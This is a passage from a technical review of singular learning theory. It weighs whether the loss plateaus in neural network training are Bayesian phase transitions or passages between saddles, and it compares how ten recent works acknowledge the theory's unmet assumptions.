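A direct test could use a teacher network and a student whose exact $\lambda$ is known, and vary the number of examples $n$. The excess test loss times $n$ should level off at $\lambda$ for the averaged Bayesian prediction and at $\lambda + \nu$ for a single posterior draw. Watanabe's matrix factorization experiment agreed with the Bayesian prediction at one sample size. Running SGD on the same datasets would show whether its excess loss also falls as $1/n$, and with what constant.

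## Are the stages seen in training Bayesian phase transitions?

During training, a network's loss often stays nearly level for a long time and then drops suddenly as the network gains a new ability. Some researchers compare these stages to Bayesian phase transitions, in which most of the posterior mass moves from one region of weight space to another as the number of examples grows.

### When two regions swap

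Suppose that regions 1 and 2 each contain a local minimum of the population loss, with losses $L_1 > L_2$ and learning coefficients $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$. If the free energy formula holds in both regions and their lower-order terms are equal, then

$$\log\frac{P(2)}{P(1)} = n(L_1 - L_2) - (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n.$$

For small $n$ the logarithmic term can dominate, and the posterior then favors region 1, which fits worse but has the lower coefficient. The posterior switches to region 2 when $n(L_1 - L_2) = (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n$. For $L_1 - L_2 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 - \lambda_1 = 5$, this happens at about $n = 4{,}170$. The switch is sharp, with region 2's share of the posterior rising from 5 to 95 percent between about 3,830 and 4,500 examples. With a loss gap of 0.001, the switch comes at about 54,500 examples.

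The exact position of the swap also depends on terms that this calculation leaves out. If region 2's lower-order terms are higher by 10, the swap moves to about 5,290 examples. Sampling noise also moves it, typically by about 1,000 examples from one dataset to another if region 2 contains the true distribution, because the difference between the two minima's log likelihoods on a single example then has a variance of about 0.02.

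If region 2 has both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, the leading terms favor it at every $n$. A swap is then possible only if the lower-order terms favor region 1.

### Why more steps are not more examples

The formula compares posteriors at different values of $n$, whereas a training curve tracks changes over steps. On a fixed dataset, the posterior is the same at step 100 as at step 100,000, so it does not undergo a transition during training. In a single pass over the data, each step adds examples, but with a fixed learning rate and batch size, the distribution of weights under SGD does not sharpen as the posterior does.

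The formula also compares local minima, and gradient flow cannot leave the basin of a strict local minimum. If gradient flow leaves a plateau, the plateau was near a saddle or in a flat region with a path to lower loss. The LLC is undefined at a saddle, so the formula's comparison is undefined there too. SGD can cross from one minimum to another only through noise or large steps.

### Passage from saddle to saddle

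Gradient flow can produce stages without any posterior. Take a two-layer linear network that learns two independent patterns, or modes, with strengths $s = 1$ and $s = 0.2$. The network represents each mode by a product $a$ of two weights, which start out equal. With loss $\frac12(s-a)^2$ for each mode, gradient flow gives

$$\dot a = 2a(s - a), \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\log\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right),$$

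where $a_0$ is the initial product and $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which $a$ reaches half its final value. For $a_0 = 10^{-6}$ the two times are 6.9 and 30.5. The loss falls from 0.52 to about 0.02, stays there, and then falls to zero.

An LLC curve from such a run could look just like a sequence of Bayesian transitions. For example, after a linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs has learned $r$ modes, it is close to optimal for a simplified target that contains only those modes. The exact formula for linear networks gives $\lambda = 37.5$, 40 and 42 for targets with zero, one and two modes. The loss therefore falls while the coefficient rises, even with unlimited data and no noise. Because the plateaus are saddles, these values are the coefficients of the simplified targets, not of the plateaus. An estimator that is insensitive to the unlearned modes might still approximate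 these values.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth activations, trained by gradient flow on squared error. If the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at scale one, the plateau's length grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r = 2$ and like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r \ge 3$. With four small layers, halving $\varepsilon$ makes the plateau about four times as long. Its length is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and targets.

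This result covers only the first escape from the saddle. When a network with a single output learns a target with several modes, it leaves the saddle once, and all the modes grow together. The staircase in the linear example therefore does not necessarily carry over to nonlinear networks.

### Polygons in a toy autoencoder

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Chen, Lau and colleagues, compares the two kinds of transition directly. The network compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU. Each feature has a weight vector in the plane. At many critical points of the loss, $k$ of these vectors form a regular polygon, or $k$-gon, and the others are zero.

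| Critical point | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5-gon with a constant output for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Representing the sixth feature fixes two weights and a bias that were free before, which raises $\lambda$ by 3/2. When an estimate of the prior's contribution is included, the free energy formula predicts that the 6-gon overtakes the 5-gon at $n = 601$. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each size and saw this happen between 600 and 700 examples.

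Under the density stated in the paper, the negative log likelihood is half the squared error, but the prediction uses the full squared error. With the half included, the predicted swap would come at about 1,320 examples, so the prediction and the experiment agree only if the sampler also used the full squared error.

They then ran SGD on 1,000 examples. In one experiment, they started near a 4-gon so that the weights would pass through high-loss critical points, and about a quarter of 30 runs showed a transition. In another, they started 400 runs from posterior samples at $n = 100$. The plateaus matched the classified critical points, and the estimated LLC rose at every observed transition.

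However, SGD and the posterior did not make the same transitions. No run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the sampled posterior already favored the 6-gon at 1,000 examples. Some runs went from the 5-gon to the version with a constant sixth output, but by the paper's formula, that transition occurs in the posterior only at about 1,600 examples, more than the runs used.

Chen and colleagues write that transitions in training and Bayesian phase transitions have no necessary relation. They propose a weaker "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which holds that for each transition seen in training, the posterior makes the same transition at some sample size. Because training lowers the loss, the hypothesis amounts to saying that $\lambda$ rises at each transition, up to lower-order terms. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for six of the eight distinct transitions and is inconclusive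 for the other two.

This tests the link between training and the posterior but does not prove it, and the saddle account also predicts rising complexity. The classification of critical points does not depend on which account is right. The same polygons describe where SGD pauses and where the posterior has its mass.

### Stages in transformers

Researchers cannot list the critical points of larger networks. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead used LLC estimates to divide training into stages. They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates over training and placed a boundary wherever it was nearly level on a logarithmic time axis. Then they looked for changes in the network within each stage. They mainly studied a two-layer language model with about three million parameters.

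| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts from the frequencies of token pairs |
| 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and predicts common longer sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

A transformer with about 50,000 parameters also went through stages when trained on in-context linear regression, in which the model must infer a linear function from examples in its input. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them by step 40,000, and later became worse on unusually large inputs. Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

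Hoogland and colleagues justify where they draw the boundaries between stages by analogy with Bayesian phase transitions, but they neither prove nor test a link to the posterior. Their descriptions of what the models learned, and when, do not depend on that link. It is less certain that LLC plateaus are better places to divide training than other points, because any long interval is likely to contain some change. One could test this by placing the boundaries at random and checking whether the other measurements fit them equally well.

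The LLC estimates also fell in several stages, although both simple accounts predict a rise. In the regression model, the fall coincided with many layer-normalization weights going to zero, which made the output insensitive to other weights. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that neither saddle-to-saddle theory nor their example of a Bayesian transition explains these stages. They note that a lower LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy. But in that case the leading terms of the free energy would have favored the simpler region from the start, so they can't explain why the network reached the more complex one first.

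Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found a clearer case. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers. In roughly the first hundred steps the loss fell steeply and the LLC estimate rose. Both then stayed level while the heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Finally the heads divided the numbers between them, and the loss and the LLC estimate fell together.

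By the phase transition formula, a region with lower loss and lower $\lambda$ is preferred at every $n$, so an ordinary Bayesian phase transition cannot explain the plateau before the division. The plateau could reflect lower-order terms, or just the time the optimizer needs to find the division.

The heads also divided the numbers when trained without weight decay, so this simplification does not require it. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that networks may naturally prefer simpler solutions. They assume that the LLC measures complexity and do not compare training with a posterior. The division of numbers between the heads is visible in the weights, so the evidence for it does not depend on the LLC or on such a comparison.

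Estimates often rise elsewhere, as in the reinforcement learning agents described earlier. But at most checkpoints, whether the estimate rises or falls, it doesn't directly measure the $\lambda$ in the phase transition formula, because that $\lambda$ requires a local minimum.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Carroll and colleagues, uses the formula to predict how training changes with the data. Their transformer has 2.65 million parameters, and each input contains examples from one of $M$ fixed linear functions, called tasks. The network can memorize the tasks or use ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks. Memorization gives a lower loss on the training distribution for any finite $M$, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

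With $M$ between 16 and 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and later moved to the memorizing solution. With 362 or more tasks, they stayed at ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off in the formula, loosely treating training time as $n$. As $M$ grows, the loss gap shrinks and the memorizing solution becomes more complex, so the networks should switch later.

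They tested the parts of this explanation. The loss gap did shrink as $M$ grew. The LLC estimate for the memorizing solution rose, and it passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary ridge stage first appeared. Above 32 tasks, the memorizing solution's estimate unexpectedly stopped rising.

These tests support the predicted order of the solutions but not the timing of the swap. They also take the coefficient of ridge regression from networks trained with many tasks. Since $\lambda$ depends on the data, ridge regression could have a different coefficient when there are few tasks, or might not be a local minimum.

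The Bayesian formula also predicts that memorization eventually prevails for every finite $M$, but the experiments did not show this. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a difference between training and Bayesian inference as possible reasons. They attribute the link between training and Bayesian inference to an "as-yet-unknown principle", so they assume the link exists and test some of its consequences.

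A difference in learning speed could also produce the temporary stage. In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model of a related classification task, the network learns to use its context faster than it memorizes. Saddle-to-saddle theory covers linear attention, a further simplification. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates a result of Zhang and colleagues that training in this case passes between saddles and learns eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. This ordering does not apply directly to the regression experiments here, because their inputs vary equally in all directions. The observation that the general solution appears first and then disappears holds under any of these explanations.

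### Grokking as a choice between basins

In grokking, the reverse case, a network memorizes its training data first and generalizes much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Cullen and colleagues, keeps the dataset fixed and explicitly avoids treating training time as sample size. It separates the question of which of two basins with nearly zero training loss the posterior favors from the question of when SGD moves between them. It addresses the first with exact formulas for learning coefficients and the second with LLC estimates along training runs.

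Two-layer networks with squared activations were trained to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. After training accuracy had leveled off, the LLC estimate peaked and then fell while validation accuracy rose sharply. The estimate used only training data, so it is a useful signal of delayed generalization whether or not SGD resembles a posterior sampler. The trace of the Hessian, an ordinary measure of curvature, followed the LLC estimate closely until the end of the transition, then rose while the LLC estimate continued to fall. Because the two moved together during the transition, the transition itself is little evidence that learning coefficients explain more than curvature does.

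The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive do not establish that the generalizing basin has the lower $\lambda$. For $p = 53$ and the 1,024 hidden units of the main experiment, the memorizing formula gives a value between

$$\tfrac12 p(2p-1) \approx 2{,}783 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12 pK = 27{,}136,$$

where $K$ is the number of hidden units. The generalizing formula gives $\frac12K(3p-1) = 80{,}896$, which is higher. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the memorizing calculation freezes the first layer. The generalizing value would also be lower if the network used fewer distinct units, but it would have to use fewer than 344 of them to fall below even the upper memorizing value.

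Watanabe's expansion does not cover this comparison either. It describes minima of the population loss, but the memorizing solution fits only the training pairs. The paper derives its coefficients under stated conditions, assumes they indicate where SGD tends to go, and says a complete theory of that connection remains open. Several theories it cites explain the delay through dynamics alone, with the network first fitting the data using nearly fixed features and only later learning better ones.

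### Varying the number of examples

An experiment closer to the theorem would train separate networks on datasets of different sizes. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on a partly synthetic benchmark. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of a description of the model plus the length of the data encoded with its help. With more data, a complex feature can shorten the encoded data by more than it lengthens the model's description. As the datasets grew, the trained networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an optimal compressor.

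So trained networks can show a Bayesian kind of trade-off when $n$ actually varies. The experiment compares networks with a compressor rather than a posterior, so it does not show that $\lambda$ determines where the swap occurs. It also provides no evidence about the order of stages within one run.

Changing one condition at a time would help separate the two accounts, because they differ in what should move a transition.

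| Change | Swap in the posterior | Passage between saddles |
|---|---|---|
| More steps on the same data | No effect | Later stages appear |
| More examples | Can change which region dominates | Little effect once the main patterns are clear |
| Smaller initial weights, same prior | No effect | Longer plateaus |

In the linear example, reducing the initial product from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ roughly doubles both waiting times, to 13.8 and 65. In the earlier Bayesian example, the posterior should favor region 1 at $n = 2{,}000$ examples and region 2 at $n = 10{,}000$, wherever training starts. If the timing of a real network's stages depended on the initial scale but not on $n$, the Bayesian formula would not explain it, even if the LLC rose at every step.

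## Which violations do researchers acknowledge?

Researchers who use singular learning theory openly acknowledge some of the gaps between its assumptions and deep learning, but write much less about others. This section compares the passages where ten works from 2020 to 2026, seven of them from September 2025 or later, set out the theory, its estimator or their limits. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it gives an impression of which gaps are acknowledged but can't establish how common any practice is.

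### SGD in place of a posterior

In October 2020, Murfet and colleagues called the averaged Bayesian prediction intractable, which limits the practical use of the $\lambda/n$ formula. They warned that approximations may not follow the formula, because the free energy and the generalization error of an approximate learner can have different learning coefficients. As a partial substitute, they trained small networks in full, then froze the early layers and sampled only the 18 weights in the last two. Even this limited averaging improved predictions over the single trained network. They then fitted a straight line to the average error against $1/n$, a rare check of how the error depends on $n$.

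Lau and colleagues write in a footnote that the LLC's role in determining which solutions a learner prefers is "only rigorously established for Bayesian learning", though they suspect it extends to SGD.

Daniel Murfet was more explicit in May 2024, in the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. When Filan asked whether phase transitions matter for real networks, Murfet said that we might expect training to resemble a posterior that changes as samples accumulate, but that this is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". He presented the resemblance as a prediction to test. He also argued that the LLC is meaningful on its own because it describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights. That justifies using the LLC to measure a trained network, but not using $\lambda$ to predict which solution training will reach.

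In *Math for AI safety*, from September 2026, Lionel Levine calls singular learning theory "exact for Bayesian learning, not directly for stochastic gradient descent". Larsson wrote a month earlier that genuine Bayesian inference is "not computationally feasible in practice" and that networks with non-analytic activations would need a separate theory.

Other papers argue that the gap is small under certain conditions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, from March 2026, gives the conditions as small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that varies slowly with the weights. As shown earlier, these conditions are not sufficient. The paper also treats a penalty $c\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the average loss as a Gaussian prior with variance $1/(2c)$. The ordinary posterior uses the total loss over $n$ examples, so the penalty becomes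 $nc\lVert w\rVert^2$ and the correct variance is $1/(2nc)$. The paper's variance is therefore too large by a factor of $n$.

*Phase Transitions in Attention*, from June 2026, compares its Bayesian theory with networks trained by the Adam optimizer. The two agree, but the agreement relies on a procedure that "filters training runs that got stuck at sub-optimal minima". The comparison therefore supports the theory's description of successful runs, but not its prediction of how often training succeeds.

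Some applied work describes selection between solutions in purely Bayesian terms. *Patterning* (2026), which studies how to choose training data that produce a desired internal structure, states that "Bayesian inference prefers simpler solutions" and measures simplicity by the LLC. This is a claim about posteriors, but readers could easily mistake it for one about training.

### Methods that use only a local posterior

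Several recent papers take the trained weights as given and sample around them, which avoids the question of where training ends up. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives two reasons for this: the global posterior is generally intractable, and researchers often care most about the particular network they have trained.

An influence function estimates how a training example $z$ affects some quantity $\phi(w)$, such as the loss on a test question. Multiply the local posterior density by $e^{-\epsilon\,\ell(z,w)}$, which gives the example slightly more weight, and let $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon$ be the average under the new density. Differentiating gives

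$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\phi]\,\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z,w),\,\phi(w)\big).$$

The covariance is over weights drawn from the local posterior, which SGLD can sample approximately. The identity holds for any sample size and at any checkpoint, as long as the averages are finite. It doesn't require independent data or relatively finite variance.

Near a minimum with second-derivative matrix $H$, the right side is approximately

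$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z)^\top\left(H + \frac{\gamma}{n}I\right)^{-1}\nabla\phi,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the Gaussian localization. Classical influence functions use $H^{-1}$, which does not exist in a singular model. The identity doesn't establish that retraining with SGD would change the network in the same way as the local posterior, so that needs its own test.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) localizes the posterior for the same reason. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies the method "at arbitrary checkpoints during training" to compare original training responses with rewritten ones. It uses the same sampled weights for both versions and treats each score as local to its checkpoint. A slope in the loss distorts these scores less than it distorts an LLC estimate, because in a quadratic basin the slope moves the center of the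 samples but leaves their covariance unchanged.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explicitly studies the network through a "local Bayesian model", its term for the neighborhood of a checkpoint. Susceptibilities measure how local posterior averages respond to small changes in the data distribution. This is a reasonable way to define a measurement, but it does not make the training run a form of Bayesian learning.

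### Misfit and the variance condition

Murfet and colleagues wrote in 2020 that realizability is "critical to standard results in singular learning theory" and referred readers to the condition of relatively finite variance for the unrealizable case. Lau and colleagues assume this condition but say it is "unclear how reasonable" it is for real data.

Levine assumes that the model contains the true distribution and lists "a mild variance bound" among the theorem's conditions. "Mild" is accurate under that assumption but would be misleading for a language model.

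Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, avoid the problem by changing the loss. In their study of the 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks of the language model Pythia-1B, the loss measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the checkpoint. As explained earlier, the checkpoint is then an exact minimum and the variance condition holds, but the result no longer concerns the network's fit to real text.

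### Dependent data and finite samples

The ten sampled papers barely discuss dependent data. Lau and colleagues write that their examples are "drawn i.i.d." (independently from one distribution), and Levine also assumes independent samples. Neither discusses whether real training data satisfy this assumption. Chen and Murfet, whose paper is outside the sample, at least specify that they assume independence between contexts rather than tokens.

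*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026) proves a theorem for data that are not identically distributed, but its experiments don't use that extension, because the sampler draws fresh trajectories from the current policy at every step. As a result, the theorem's reweighting factors are all 1, and there is no fixed dataset of size $n$. The sample size enters only through the chosen value of $n\beta$.

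Murfet said in the interview that the expansion has lower-order terms that nobody knows in general, and that at finite $n$ these could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems. In the toy autoencoder with polygon solutions, he said, the constant term was large enough to matter at the dataset sizes used. He also speculated that the prior's contribution to this term might account for effects of the initial weights. He had not worked this out, and the earlier example with output $w^2x$ shows that a starting distribution and a prior can favor opposite solutions.

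The sampler is another source of error. When asked about scale, Murfet said that SGLD is accurate for deep linear networks, but said of language models, "we have basically no idea about that". He trusted changes in the estimates more than their absolute values. The reinforcement learning paper calls its own SGLD estimator "likely to be asymptotically biased" and says the bias depends on the step size. It adds that existing convergence results rest on assumptions that typically fail for neural networks.

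Ji and colleagues found that, at the usual localization strength, sampling shifted individual weights by several times their own size, which was enough to alter the predictions. Localization strong enough to prevent this makes the samples depend only on the prior, not on the loss. Ji's group therefore restricted the samples to a region where predictions stay nearly the same, and compared each estimate with a quadratic approximation on the same samples. Changes in average curvature tracked changes in how much each component mattered for matching brackets, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this relationship was a trend shared by the whole model, and ordinary curvature was enough to find it.

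### Weights that are not at a minimum

Lau and colleagues raise the concern that their estimator uses the data twice. They saw no harm from this in deep linear networks, but the outputs in those experiments had no noise, so reusing the data could distort the estimate very little.

In a regular, correctly specified model with noise, reusing the training data improves the estimate. The fitted weights have a training loss about $d/(2n)$ lower than $L_n(w_0)$ on average. The samples center on the fitted weights, so measuring the loss relative to those weights gives $d/2$ if we ignore localization. Measuring it relative to the true weights subtracts $d/(2\log n)$, which makes the estimate 7 percent too low for a million examples. Singular models have no such simple formula.

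Levine poses the problem at saddles as an open question for mathematicians. One quantity he suggests is an exponent for the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below. He asks whether the right quantity increases as a deep linear network learns more modes.

This candidate exponent cannot exceed 1 at a saddle, so it could not reproduce the rising coefficients of the simplified targets in the earlier ten-by-ten example. Some weights near the saddle have a higher loss than the saddle and some a lower one, and any line from a higher-loss weight to a lower-loss one crosses the saddle's loss. The part of the line within $\varepsilon$ of that loss has length at least proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the volume of weights within $\varepsilon$ of that loss shrinks no faster than $\varepsilon$.

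A survey that introduces the LLC may leave out these difficulties. An appendix to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the LLC at a local minimum that training is supposed to reach. It does not mention realizability, independence or the variance condition, which is defensible because the volume exponent requires none of them. But it also presents the theory as an analysis of learning and generalization without mentioning that the learner is Bayesian.

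### The ten works compared

In the table, "assumed" means that a work writes down the condition without discussing whether it holds, and "stated" means that it acknowledges a limitation or a condition that needs checking. "Argued" means that it gives reasons why the violation does little harm, and "avoided" means that its method does not need the condition. A dash means only that the passages compared do not address the point.

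| Work | SGD instead of a posterior | Misfit or variance | Dependent data | Finite $n$ | Not at a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murfet and colleagues, October 2020 | Stated | Stated | – | Tested in small networks | – |
| Lau and colleagues, 2023 | Stated | Stated | Assumed | Assumed | Data reuse tested |
| Murfet, interviewed by Filan, May 2024 | Stated | – | – | Stated | – |
| *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, September 2025 | Avoided | – | – | – | – |
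| *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, January 2026 | – | Stated | Partly removed by proof | – | – |
| *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, March 2026 | Argued | – | – | – | Stated |
| *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, September 2026 | Avoided | – | – | – | Avoided |
| *Math for AI safety*, September 2026 | Stated | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Stated |
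| Ji and colleagues, November 2026 | – | Avoided | – | Stated | Avoided |
| Barez and colleagues, November 2026 | – | – | – | – | Assumed |

Seven of the ten works have an entry for the gap between SGD and the posterior, more than for any other violation. Six have an entry for weights that are not at a minimum, five for misfit, five for finite $n$, and three for dependent data. Two of those last three only assume independence. None of the entries records a test of the variance condition or of independence on real training data. Some dashes are harmless, since the covariance identity behind Bayesian influence functions needs neither condition. Dashes matter more when a paper uses $\lambda$ to compare free energies or predict generalization.
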